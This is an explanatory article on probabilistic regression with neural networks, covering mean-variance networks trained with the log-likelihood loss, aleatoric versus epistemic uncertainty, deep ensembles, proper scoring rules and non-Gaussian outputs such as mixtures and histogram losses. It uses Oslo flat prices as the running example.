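# Probabilistic regression with a log-likelihood loss: uncertainty from a single neural network

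## What does it mean for a neural network to predict a distribution?

Probabilistic regression predicts a number together with a probability distribution for it. Given some facts about a flat, an ordinary regression model outputs one price. A probabilistic model outputs a distribution over prices, called the predictive distribution, which shows how far the sale price could plausibly be from the best guess. A bank that has lent against the flat can use this distribution to judge how low the price might be. A neural network needs only an extra output and a different training objective to make such predictions, and the method dates from 1994.

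### One price per flat

Flat prices make a good running example. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, studied 26,362 flat sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. For each sale they had the price and 17 facts about the flat, such as its size, floor, number of bedrooms and coordinates. The average price was 4.28 million Norwegian kroner, roughly $385,000. Predicting the price from the facts is a regression problem. The facts are the input, the price is the target, and the task is to find a function from input to target that also works for flats outside the data.

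A neural network is a very flexible function of this kind, with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The network predicts prices for a batch of sales, a loss function measures the errors, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats many thousands of times.

The usual loss is the squared error, (y − f(x))², where y is the real price and f(x) the predicted one. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), gives the standard result that the function with the lowest expected squared error returns the average of y for each x, whatever the shape of the distribution around that average. Suppose three flats have identical entries in the data and sold for 3.6, 4.0 and 5.0 million kroner. The best prediction under squared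 error is their mean price, 4.2 million. The best prediction is also 4.2 million for another three flats with identical entries that sold for 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 million. The network outputs the same number in both cases, although it is typically off by more than half a million in the first and by less than a hundred thousand in the second.

The best model that Hjort and colleagues report is a collection of decision trees that, like an ordinary network, gives a single output. Its predictions were within 10% of the sale price for 71% of flats and within 20% for about 94%. Those results are respectable, but a seller can't use average figures like these to tell whether a particular flat is among the remaining 6%.

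A simple way to add uncertainty to a point prediction is to draw a band of the same width around every predicted price, wide enough to contain 90% of sales. Hjort and colleagues tried this, and the band contained about 90% of sales overall. But the share it contained generally varied more between parts of the city than it did for bands whose width adapted to the flat. The fixed-width bands were also generally the widest relative to price.

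The patch fails because the noise in flat prices is heteroscedastic, meaning its size depends on the input. Valuation errors tend to grow with the price of the home, and they differ between neighbourhoods. Noise that is the same size everywhere is called homoscedastic. Bishop and Qazaz noted in the 1990s that most conventional treatments of regression assume this, and argued that input-dependent noise is more realistic in many applications.

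### A second output

In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend added a second output to the network. The first output still estimates the mean, and the second estimates the variance, which is the average squared difference between the target and its mean for a given input. Together they define a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, for each input. This design is now usually called a mean-variance network.

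For both groups of flats above, the ideal predicted mean is 4.2 million. The ideal variance for the first group is about 0.35, which gives a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.59 million, so the Gaussian puts 95% of its probability between roughly 3.0 and 5.4 million. For the second group, the standard deviation is about 0.08 million and the 95% range is 4.04 to 4.36 million. The predicted variance captures the difference in spread between the groups, which is lost when a network is trained with squared error.

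In the simplest design, the inputs pass through several layers of intermediate quantities, called hidden units, and both outputs are weighted sums of the last layer. Nix and Weigend gave the variance output its own hidden layer, which received both the raw inputs and the hidden units used for the mean. They worried that hidden units trained to predict the price may be poorly suited to predicting the error, and in their experiments the fully shared version did worse. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) lists two completely separate networks as an alternative.

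The raw second output z is a weighted sum and can be negative, so it must be made positive to serve as a variance. Nix and Weigend used the exponential function, exp(z). Many later networks use the softplus function, log(1 + exp(z)), instead. The two are nearly equal when z is very negative, and even at z = −2 the exponential gives 0.135 and softplus 0.127. For positive z, the exponential grows much faster. At z = 3 it gives about 20 and softplus about 3, so softplus is less likely to produce sudden, very large variances. Implementations often also add a small constant, such as one millionth, to keep the variance away from zero.

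The Oslo data include the prices but not how uncertain each price was, so the network has no variance labels to learn from. It learns the variance by minimising the log-likelihood loss (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the network gave to the observed price. In place of labels, this loss uses the squared errors of the mean output and pulls the variance output towards them.

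Nix and Weigend checked this on artificial data with noise they had chosen themselves. They trained on 1,000 points and tested on 100,000 new ones. Of the new points, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The match is very close, though the problem had only one input and the noise really was Gaussian.

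Squared errors on the training data are often too small to be a good guide to the noise. A network with enough weights can overfit, which means it reproduces every training price almost exactly, including the random noise, but does worse on new data. A variance output that learns from these small training errors will be far too small.

The remedy is to use held-out data, which play no part in fitting the mean. Nix and Weigend split their data in half, fitted the mean on one half, and fitted the variance to the errors on the other. They then trained everything together on a fresh split. Testing also requires held-out data. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test set to make decisions about the model, so a careful project keeps at least two held-out sets, one for choices and corrections and one for the final score.

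### Two reasons to be unsure

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the field's central distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but studying a fair coin would not tell them how it will land.

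The uncertainty in the coin example is aleatoric, meaning that the target's spread remains no matter how much data of the same kind we collect. In the dictionary example, we are uncertain about the right prediction. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

Flat prices in Oslo involve both kinds of uncertainty. Hjort and colleagues mention that the weather around the open day and the bidding strategies in the auction influence the final price and are hard to account for in advance. Two identical flats can therefore sell for different sums, and more sales data would not change that. The district of Sentrum, a centre of offices and tourist attractions, is an example of epistemic uncertainty, because the data contain no sales there. A network will still output a price for a flat in Sentrum, but we can't tell whether it is a good one. A few dozen sales from the district would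 help a great deal.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the choice of inputs. If the data recorded the state of the kitchen, some of the scatter among "identical" flats would become predictable. Zillow, an American property website that values homes with a neural network, provides a rough illustration. In figures from July 2025, its median error was 7.01% for homes that were not for sale and 1.83% for homes on the market, where the model also has the listing data. The two groups contain different homes, so the listing data may not explain the whole gap, but it plainly contains a lot of information whose effect would otherwise look like noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that extra inputs reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification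 for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention.

The phrase "more data" is also ambiguous, because it matters where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. There are two possible inputs, and all the training data come from the first, where the target is a fair coin flip. At the second input, the target equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that has no influence on the first. Unlimited data from the first input reveal nothing about the hidden bit, but a single observation at the second reveals it. The uncertainty at the second input is therefore not aleatoric, even though more data from the first would never reduce it. Sentrum is a milder case, since nearby sales carry at least some information about it. It is therefore sensible to define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that some obtainable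 data would reduce, possibly data from new inputs.

Sentrum is also an example of distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in the training data. Two other examples are applying the Oslo model to detached houses, when every sale in the data was a flat, and applying it to sales ten years later. Hjort and colleagues tested on random held-out sales from the same two years, which can't detect any of these problems.

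The variance output of a mean-variance network only roughly measures aleatoric uncertainty, though people commonly describe it that way. The network learns it from the errors of the predicted mean, which include the model's own shortcomings as well as the noise. In Nix and Weigend's second experiment, on recordings of a laser's intensity, the only noise was small rounding error, so they interpreted the predicted variance as showing where their model fitted badly.

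Molecules are a second example of this. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) predict energies and other properties for QM9, a standard collection of small molecules whose properties come from quantum-chemical calculations. Repeating a calculation gives the same number, so there is hardly any randomness in the target. An input-dependent variance still lowered the test NLL on one of the electronic energies, from −1.69 with constant variance to −1.94. The variance mostly reflected which molecules were hard for the network to predict. Jordahn and colleagues say that, in general, the variance absorbs the whole residual error and treats it as aleatoric.

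But the variance output can only account for errors that occur in the data. Sentrum contributes none, so training doesn't force the variance to be large there.

### Three routes to an uncertainty

That gap is the usual reason for using ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same task whose predictions are combined. Neural networks suit this because training the same design twice from different random weights gives two different functions that fit the data about equally well. The two should roughly agree where sales are plentiful but may disagree in Sentrum.

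This leaves three ways to get an uncertainty out of neural networks, and the names matter because people mix them up constantly.

- **Single probabilistic network.** One network, trained on the log-likelihood loss, outputs a distribution. The mean-variance network is the standard case.
- **Squared-error ensemble.** Several networks, trained on squared error, each output one number. The user reads the spread of those numbers as uncertainty after training, which makes this the post-hoc route.
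- **Deep ensemble.** Several networks, trained separately from different random starts and each on the log-likelihood loss, each output a distribution. The user averages the distributions.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* and recommend five networks as a default. For regression, these ensembles are usually made up of mean-variance networks, as Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) note in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*.

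Suppose we want to predict the price of a flat in a district with thousands of sales, where prices of similar flats have a standard deviation of about 0.5 million kroner. Five networks trained with squared error predict 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 and 4.3 million. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.06 million, roughly an eighth of the uncertainty in the sale price. The predictions are close because each network has learned the average price, and their spread doesn't measure how much prices vary around that average. A single mean-variance network, if training went well, outputs a standard deviation near 0.5 million. A deep ensemble of such networks gives a slightly larger one because it also includes the disagreement among its members.

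The term "post-hoc" can be confusing. Jordahn and colleagues use it for a method that trains a network on squared error, freezes it, and then fits a variance output on held-out data with the log-likelihood loss. This method is still a variant of the single probabilistic network and does not involve reading off a spread.

The more serious mistake is to conclude that ensembles are unnecessary because a single network trained with the log-likelihood loss can beat a squared-error ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two on a toy problem with 20 training points. They found that the spread of the squared-error ensemble, which they call a commonly used heuristic, was a worse measure of uncertainty than the variance learned by the single network. But a deep ensemble, which combined five log-likelihood networks, did better than the single one, especially far from the training data.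 The problem is small and they judged the results from plots, so the experiment is only weak evidence about real data.

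## What does the log-likelihood loss reward?

The log-likelihood loss judges a whole predictive distribution by a single observed value. The two outputs of a mean-variance network, μ and σ², define a Gaussian with this density at the observed value y:

p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Minus the natural logarithm of the density is the loss:

NLL = log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2π)

The last term is about 0.92 whatever the network outputs, so the worked examples below leave it out. Many papers write the first term as ½ log σ², which is equivalent.

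### Two opposing terms

The second term is the squared error divided by twice the variance. It shrinks as σ grows, so if it were the whole loss, a network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting an enormous variance for every flat. The first term, log σ, prevents this because it increases with σ.

Suppose the predicted mean is off by 2. The loss is 0 + 4/2 = 2.00 with a standard deviation of 1, 0.69 + 4/8 = 1.19 with a standard deviation of 2, and 1.39 + 4/32 = 1.51 with a standard deviation of 4. Of the three, the loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the error. This holds in general, because the derivative of the loss with respect to σ is 1/σ − (y − μ)²/σ³, which is zero only when σ equals the size of the error.

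If σ is the same for every input, the first term is a constant and the second is the squared error times a constant. Nix and Weigend point out that their method then reduces to ordinary squared-error training. So training on squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian noise with constant variance.

The value of the loss means little by itself. A density is a probability per unit of the target, so it changes with the units and can exceed 1, which makes the loss negative. Recording the Oslo prices in kroner instead of millions of kroner adds log(1,000,000), about 13.8, to every model's loss, but the differences between models stay the same. If one model's average loss is lower than another's by d, the geometric mean of the densities it gave the observed values is e^d times higher. For example, the improvement of 0.25 that Jordahn and colleagues got on a molecular energy corresponds to a rise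 of about 28% in this mean.

### The best prediction for one input

The network has to output σ before anyone knows the price, and flats with identical entries sell for different sums. What counts is therefore the average loss over all the values the target could take for that input. Call the true mean of the target m and its true variance s². The average squared distance between the target and a prediction μ is s² + (m − μ)², so the expected loss is

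log σ + (s² + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²)

For any σ, this is smallest when μ = m. The expression then has the same form as the loss for a single error, with s² in place of the squared error, so the best variance is σ² = s². The minimiser is therefore the true conditional mean and variance.

This derivation uses only the target's mean and variance, so the target doesn't have to be Gaussian. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) gives the matching formula for any distribution with a finite variance. The prices of the three flats, 3.6, 4.0 and 5.0 million kroner, are far from Gaussian, but the Gaussian with the lowest average loss still has their mean and their variance, 0.35.

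The same flats show how much the loss rewards a variance that depends on the input. The other group, which sold for 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 million, has a variance of only 0.0067. A model that predicts a mean of 4.2 million for both groups has an average loss of at least −0.37 if they share one variance, but can reach −1.02 if each group has its own. The predicted prices are the same in both cases, but separate variances give the observed prices nearly twice the density.

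A Gaussian with the right mean and variance can still describe the target poorly. If a target is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the best Gaussian has mean 5 and standard deviation 5, and its density is highest at 5, a value that never occurs. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is the general form of this loss and equals twice the Gaussian loss, up to a constant. Two forecasts with the same mean and variance get the same score, even if only one has the right shape. A network needs a non-Gaussian output distribution to capture the shape.

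### What happens when the mean is wrong

So far the predicted mean has been correct. Suppose instead that it is stuck at a distance b from the true mean, perhaps because the network is too small or has stopped training early. The expected loss is then log σ + (s² + b²)/(2σ²), and the best variance is

σ² = s² + b²

When the noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by b = 2, the expected loss is lowest, at 1.30, if the network outputs a variance of 5, five times the noise variance. Outputting the true noise variance would give an expected loss of 2.50. In the quiet group of flats, predicting a mean of 4.6 million instead of 4.2 would raise the best standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.41 million, about what it would be if prices there really were erratic.

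Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use this result to argue that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are systematically too high wherever the mean is biased. They note that better training methods can reduce b, but any remaining error still adds to the variance. (Their main text's version of the formula counts the noise twice because it uses the observed value instead of the true mean. The appendix gives the correct version.)

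*Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) notes that other kinds of model have the same problem, especially when the data contain no repeated measurements at the same input. Repeats help because the scatter among several targets with the same input measures the noise directly. Data on flats rarely include repeats, so a predicted variance of 5 could be all noise, or it could be a noise variance of 1 plus the squared error of a mean that is off by 2, and we can't tell which from the output.

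Jiménez and colleagues tested how much this matters with artificial data. For inputs below 0.4, the true curve swings up and down several times and the noise is small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.16. Above 0.4, the curve is simple and the noise is larger. They trained a deep ensemble of ten mean-variance networks. Below 0.4, the networks missed the true curve and predicted far more variance than the noise really had. Increasing the training set from 100 to 500 points reduced the average gap between the predicted and true noise levels across test inputs from 0.24 to 0.12, but the networks still overestimated the noise below 0.4.

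The networks also agreed with one another there, so their disagreement gave little warning that they were wrong. Someone reading the two numbers would conclude that the data were noisy and the model was fine, when the opposite was true. This problem was designed to be hard in one place, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. The same pattern also appeared in a real regression data set.

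### The laser experiment

The noise level in real data is rarely known, so it is hard to check how much of a predicted variance comes from noise. Nix and Weigend's laser recordings are an exception because their only noise came from rounding to whole numbers and was about ±0.5 everywhere.

The task was to predict the next intensity from 25 past values. Nix and Weigend had 1,000 measurements for training, which they interpolated to get more training examples, and about 24,000 later ones for evaluation. They trained the mean first, then the variance with the mean frozen, then everything together, as they had on their artificial data. They treated 0.25, the square of 0.5, as the smallest meaningful variance.

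On the evaluation data, the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.50 to 6.92. The largest value corresponds to a variance of about 48, and rounding can explain at most 0.25 of that, or half a percent. If the prediction is right, the rest is model error. The large values appeared where the laser's intensity was high and around sudden changes in its oscillation, where large errors are plausible.

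The predicted standard deviation loosely tracked the size of the actual errors, with a correlation of 0.37 on the evaluation data. Even a perfect prediction would not reach 1, because the size of any single error is partly random. In the artificial problem from the same paper, the true noise level had a correlation of only 0.58 with the size of the errors, and the network's estimate reached 0.55. The laser result is weaker, but adding the variance output while the mean stayed frozen still lowered the average loss on the evaluation data from 7.21 to 5.63.

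But the predicted widths were too small. On the evaluation data, 63.1% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 88.0% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. Errors beyond two standard deviations were more than twice as common as they should have been. On the training data the shares were 69.4% and 94.9%, close to the Gaussian values. Nix and Weigend knew that the errors were not Gaussian. The mean squared error, as a share of the target's variance, was about ten times larger on the evaluation data than on the training data. The variance output had been trained on errors smaller than those on the evaluation data, a problem that becomes much worse in large networks.

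The final stage also improved the mean. Squared error on the evaluation data fell by about 11%, although it rose slightly on the training data. Seitzer and colleagues later found cases where the same loss makes the mean much worse because of its gradients. The laser experiment uses only one series and one small network, so it can't show which outcome is more typical.

### Narrow mistakes cost more than wide ones

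The loss penalizes a distribution that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor. If the predicted mean is correct and the predicted standard deviation is k times the true one, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by log k + 1/(2k²) − ½.

| Predicted standard deviation, relative to the true one | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 6.11 |
| half | 0.81 |
| 10% too small | 0.01 |
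| 10% too large | 0.01 |
| double | 0.32 |
| four times | 0.92 |

Predicting half the true standard deviation raises the average loss by 0.81, and predicting double raises it by 0.32. The gap widens quickly for larger errors, because a narrow distribution divides the squared error by a very small number, while the loss for a wide one grows only logarithmically. Close to the true value, predictions that are too narrow or too wide raise the loss by small and nearly equal amounts. A 10% error in the predicted width changes the average loss by only about 0.01, which is easy to miss on a small test set.

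The heavy penalty for surprises makes the loss sensitive to outliers. Suppose 100 sales have the same input and the predicted mean is right. The squared errors of 99 sales average 1, but the last sale is off by 20, perhaps because someone mistyped the price. The best predicted variance is the average squared error, (99 + 400)/100, or about 5, the same as when the mean was off by 2. That one sale more than doubles the predicted standard deviation for the other 99. Pic and colleagues note that forecasts fitted with the log score may be too wide for this reason.

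A variance of 5 is misleading if the outlying price was a typing error, but correct if one flat in a hundred really does sell for a very different price. But a Gaussian can only express a rare large error by widening the distribution for every flat.

### Proper scoring rules

The derivation of the minimiser covered only the mean and variance of a Gaussian. A more general property of the log-likelihood loss, from forecasting theory, holds for any distribution a network might output.

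A scoring rule takes a predicted distribution and the value that occurred, and returns a number. Here a lower number is better, though some authors use the opposite sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score for weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy first clearly stated the general condition for such a score in 1956.

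The condition is that the true distribution must get the best score on average. Let q be the true distribution of the target Y and let S(p, y) be the score of a forecast p when the value y occurs. The rule S is proper if, for every q and every p,

average of S(q, Y) ≤ average of S(p, Y), with Y drawn from q

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and her reward is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she announces the probability r, her expected reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1, so she does best by announcing that rain is certain. Under the log score, announcing 70% gives an expected loss of 0.61, 90% gives 0.76, and 100% gives an infinite loss, because that forecast gives dry weather a probability of zero.

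*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a similar failure in the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians have used to compare models. The criterion adds the squared error to the predicted variance. If the predicted mean is correct, its expected value is s² + σ², where s² is the true variance and σ² is the predicted variance. This is smallest at σ = 0, so the criterion favours claiming perfect certainty. The Gaussian loss prevents this by dividing the squared error by the predicted variance.

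Squared error by itself is proper but not strictly proper. It is lowest for every forecast with the right mean, however wide or narrow.

The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. It rests on the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = p(Y)/q(Y), the ratio of the predicted density to the true one, and take the average over values of Y drawn from q:

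average of log(p(Y)/q(Y)) ≤ average of p(Y)/q(Y) − 1

The average on the right is the integral of q(y) · p(y)/q(y), which simplifies to the integral of p over the values that can occur. This is at most 1, because p is a probability density, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The average of log p(Y) is therefore no larger than the average of log q(Y). The loss has the opposite sign, so the expected loss of p is at least that of q. The two are equal only if p(y)/q(y) is 1 at practically every value that can occur, which means that p = q.

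This result is Gibbs' inequality, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite it to justify training each member of a deep ensemble on the log-likelihood loss. It extends to regression, where every input has its own distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem that the average score over all inputs is lowest when the prediction matches the true conditional distribution at almost every input, and that only proper scoring rules guarantee this. How closely a real network can match the true distribution depends on the form of its output distribution, its size and its data. If the network can only output a Gaussian and the true distribution is not Gaussian, the expected loss is lowest for the Gaussian with the true mean and variance.

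The proof also splits the expected loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the true distribution q, which is the expected loss from predicting q itself, and no model can remove it. The second is the average of log(q(Y)/p(Y)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra expected loss from predicting p instead of q. The figures of 0.81 and 0.32 for a halved and a doubled width are Kullback–Leibler divergences. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, identify the first part with aleatoric uncertainty and relate the second to epistemic uncertainty. Computing the split requires the true distribution, so with real data they can only approximate it.

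Comparing losses across data sets is risky because their entropies can differ. The lowest possible Gaussian loss is −0.03 for the noisy group of flats and −2.01 for the quiet group. A model that doubles the correct standard deviation in the quiet group scores −1.69, much better than the best possible Gaussian in the noisy group. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise comparing scores directly only when the forecasts concern exactly the same cases.

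Propriety also doesn't determine how to rank two wrong forecasts, and proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data. Suppose the true distribution is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and two Gaussian forecasts have the right mean but standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The log score ranks the wide forecast higher, with an extra loss of 0.32 relative to the true distribution, against 0.81 for the narrow one. The usual alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the observed value. It is also strictly proper, but it ranks the narrow forecast higher, with an extra loss of 0.05 against 0.09.

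Part of the difference is that the log score depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, under mild conditions, it is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Bernardo thought a forecast's score should depend on nothing else. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, because a forecast that puts most of its probability just beside the observed value then gets no credit for being close. The choice of score matters most for large misses, where the log score's penalty grows with the square of the error and the CRPS grows only in proportion to it.

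## Which distribution should the network output?

A mean-variance network always outputs a Gaussian, but the log-likelihood loss works with any density. The choice matters whenever the target's distribution around its mean isn't bell-shaped.

### What a wrong shape costs

Suppose that, for one input, the target falls near +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. Flat prices could look like this if the data left out whether a flat had been renovated. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 0.01, so the best Gaussian has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its 50% interval, from −0.68 to 0.68, contains fewer than one outcome in a thousand, while its 90% interval, from −1.65 to 1.65, contains practically all of them.

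No single rescaling fixes this, because the 50% interval would have to be about 1.5 times as wide to contain half the outcomes, while the 90% interval would have to be about a third narrower. Methods that correct intervals after training can adjust each level separately, but an interval centred on 0 still covers the empty gap.

The Gaussian's poor fit also raises the loss. Comparing distributions of different shapes requires the constant 0.92 that the earlier examples left out. With it, the best Gaussian has an expected loss of 1.42, and the true two-cluster distribution has −0.19. The difference of 1.61 means that the true distribution's density at the observed values is, in geometric mean, about five times the Gaussian's.

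### Heavier tails for outliers

A milder mismatch occurs when the target has one peak but produces more large surprises than a Gaussian allows. The Laplace distribution is the simplest alternative. It has a centre μ and a scale b, and its loss is

NLL = log(2b) + |y − μ| / b

The penalty grows in proportion to the error instead of its square. With a constant b, the loss reduces to absolute error, just as the Gaussian loss with constant variance reduces to squared error. The best b is the average absolute error, and the best μ is the median of the target. For the three flats that sold for 3.6, 4.0 and 5.0 million kroner, the best μ is 4.0 million, not the mean of 4.2. This is a drawback for a bank that wants to add up the value of a thousand flats, because medians don't add up to the total.

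The Student-t distribution has a centre μ, a scale s and a third number ν, the degrees of freedom, which sets how heavy the tails are:

NLL = log s + ((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + (y − μ)² / (νs²)) + c(ν)

The last term depends only on ν. As ν grows, the distribution approaches a Gaussian. For small ν, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error. With a scale of 1, an error of 20 adds 200 to the Gaussian loss, 20 to the Laplace loss and about 10 to the Student-t loss with ν = 3. The network can output ν for each input, or the user can fix it.

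The same property weakens the correction of bad predictions. In the Student-t loss with ν = 3 and s = 1, an error of 1 pulls on the mean output with a strength of 1, but an error of 20 pulls with a strength of only 0.2, compared with 20 in the Gaussian loss. The weak pull is useful if someone mistyped the price, but it slows training if the network hasn't learned about penthouses yet.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared output distributions on forecasting networks that other groups had already trained. It kept each network's internal features and trained new output layers on top to predict a Gaussian, a Student-t, a mixture of four different distributions, or a set of quantiles. The Gaussian was significantly worse calibrated than the others, meaning its predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies less closely. Since the output layers used the same features, the shape of the output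 is the likely cause.

### Mixtures

Laplace and Student-t distributions still have a single peak, so they can't describe the two clusters. Christopher Bishop's mixture density network, from 1994, can. It outputs K Gaussians and a weight for each:

p(y) = π₁ N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K²)

The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates K raw outputs and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the mixture density. With K = 1, the model is an ordinary mean-variance network. With K = 2, means of ±1, standard deviations of 0.1 and equal weights, the mixture matches the two-cluster target exactly and reaches the lowest possible loss of −0.19.

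Mixtures are hard to train, partly because the loss has no lower limit. With the three identical flats, one Gaussian can centre exactly on 3.6 million and shrink its standard deviation towards zero, while the other covers 4.0 and 5.0 million. The density at 3.6 million then goes to infinity, so the loss keeps falling even though the prediction is useless. A single Gaussian can't do this, because it has to cover all three prices. Keeping every standard deviation above a small constant prevents the collapse, but the user then has to choose that constant as well as K.

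### Histograms

With a histogram output, the user doesn't have to choose a family of curves. The user divides the range of the target into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin through a softmax. If every bin has width w, the density inside bin i is its probability h_i divided by w. The log-likelihood loss for a value in that bin is −log h_i + log w. Since log w is constant, training the network is equivalent to training a classifier to predict which bin the value falls in.

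This simple version has a flaw: the loss makes no use of the order of the bins. A network that puts most of its probability in the bin next to the right one pays as much as a network that puts it five million kroner away. Imani and White (2018), in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, addressed this with the histogram loss, which smooths the target. The rule of thumb in the longer follow-up by Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, is 100 bins and a smoothing width σ of twice the bin width. For Oslo flats it could work like this:

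1. Divide the range from 0 to 10 million kroner into 100 bins, each 0.1 million wide. (The rule also extends the range by 3σ at each end, so that the smoothed targets fit inside.)
2. Replace each sale price with a Gaussian centred on it, with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 million, and compute the share c_i of this Gaussian that falls in each bin. A flat that sold for 4.25 million gives about 20% to its own bin, 17% to each neighbour, 12% to each of the next two, and so on.
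3. Compute the network's probabilities h_i for the same bins.
4. Minimise −Σ c_i log h_i, the cross-entropy, which is lowest when h_i = c_i in every bin.
5. To predict a single price, average the bin centres, weighted by h_i.

The loss is now smaller for a near miss than for a far one. Imani and colleagues prove that the best prediction under this loss is the true distribution smoothed by the same Gaussian, and that its mean is off by at most half a bin width, which here is 0.05 million kroner. But the smoothing also adds σ² to the variance. The quiet group of flats has a true standard deviation of 0.08 million, while the best histogram would have one of about 0.22 million. This didn't matter to Imani and colleagues, who mostly wanted a good mean, but anyone who wants an interval needs a σ well below the true standard deviation.

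### Why a histogram can improve the mean

Predicting a histogram and keeping only its mean can give more accurate predictions than training on the mean directly. In the 2024 experiments, one task was to predict the relative position of a CT image from 385 features. The average absolute error on test data was 0.176 for squared-error training, 0.153 for a mixture density network and 0.098 for the histogram loss. Without smoothing, the histogram's error was 0.335, worse than squared-error training.

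The gain was less clear on other measures and data. The root mean squared error on the CT data was 0.274 for the histogram loss and 0.267 for squared error, although the 2018 paper had found the histogram loss better on that measure too. That paper found only a slight improvement on a data set of songs and their release years.

Both papers tested and rejected a popular explanation for the histogram loss's advantage over squared error, which was that predicting a whole distribution is a harder task and forces the network to learn better internal features. They froze the features that a network had learned with the histogram loss and fitted a new squared-error output on top. If the features were the source of the gain, this network should have matched the original, but its test error rose to 2.5. The 2024 paper also added the histogram as a side task for a squared-error network, which didn't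 help.

Imani and White argue instead that the histogram loss is easier to optimise. Its gradient with respect to the raw score of bin i is h_i − c_i, which always lies between −1 and 1. The gradient of squared error is proportional to the error, so it can be very large and change quickly. In their experiments, the histogram loss gave steadier gradients and the training error fell much faster. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and the 2024 paper describes its optimisation results as preliminary. The softmax also explains part of the gain, because it makes the output a more flexible function of the last layer than a single weighted sum. A network with a softmax layer trained on a form of squared error reached 0.105 on the CT data, almost as good as the histogram loss, but it did worse on the other three data sets.

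The advantage also depends on the network. In forecasts of the oil temperature in electricity transformers, the histogram loss helped an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a series step by step, on all four data sets. With a simple linear model, it raised the squared error on one of them from 0.07 to 0.38. Imani and colleagues suggest that the loss most helps networks with unstable gradients, a problem linear models don't have.

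Histograms also need a range chosen in advance, and any price outside it gets zero probability. Imani and colleagues give the number of views of an online video as a hard case. A range that covers viral videos needs either a huge number of bins or very wide ones, and a narrower range excludes real outcomes.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Every output so far has a density, so the log-likelihood loss can train it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the previous section compared with the log score, needs no density. Let F(z) be the predicted probability that the target is at most z. The score is

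CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} is 0 below the observed value y and 1 from there upwards. An equivalent form uses X and X′, two independent draws from the predictive distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = average of |X − y| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

The first term rewards draws close to the observed value, and the second rewards spread. Without the second term, the best forecast would put all its probability on the median. The result has the same units as the target and equals the absolute error when the forecast has no spread.

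The second form is useful because it can train a network that can only generate samples. Suppose three samples are 4.0, 4.2 and 4.6 million kroner and the flat sells for 4.1 million. The average distance from the samples to the price is 0.233. The average distance between samples, over all nine ordered pairs including each sample paired with itself, is 0.267. The score is the first average minus half the second, 0.233 − 0.133 = 0.10.

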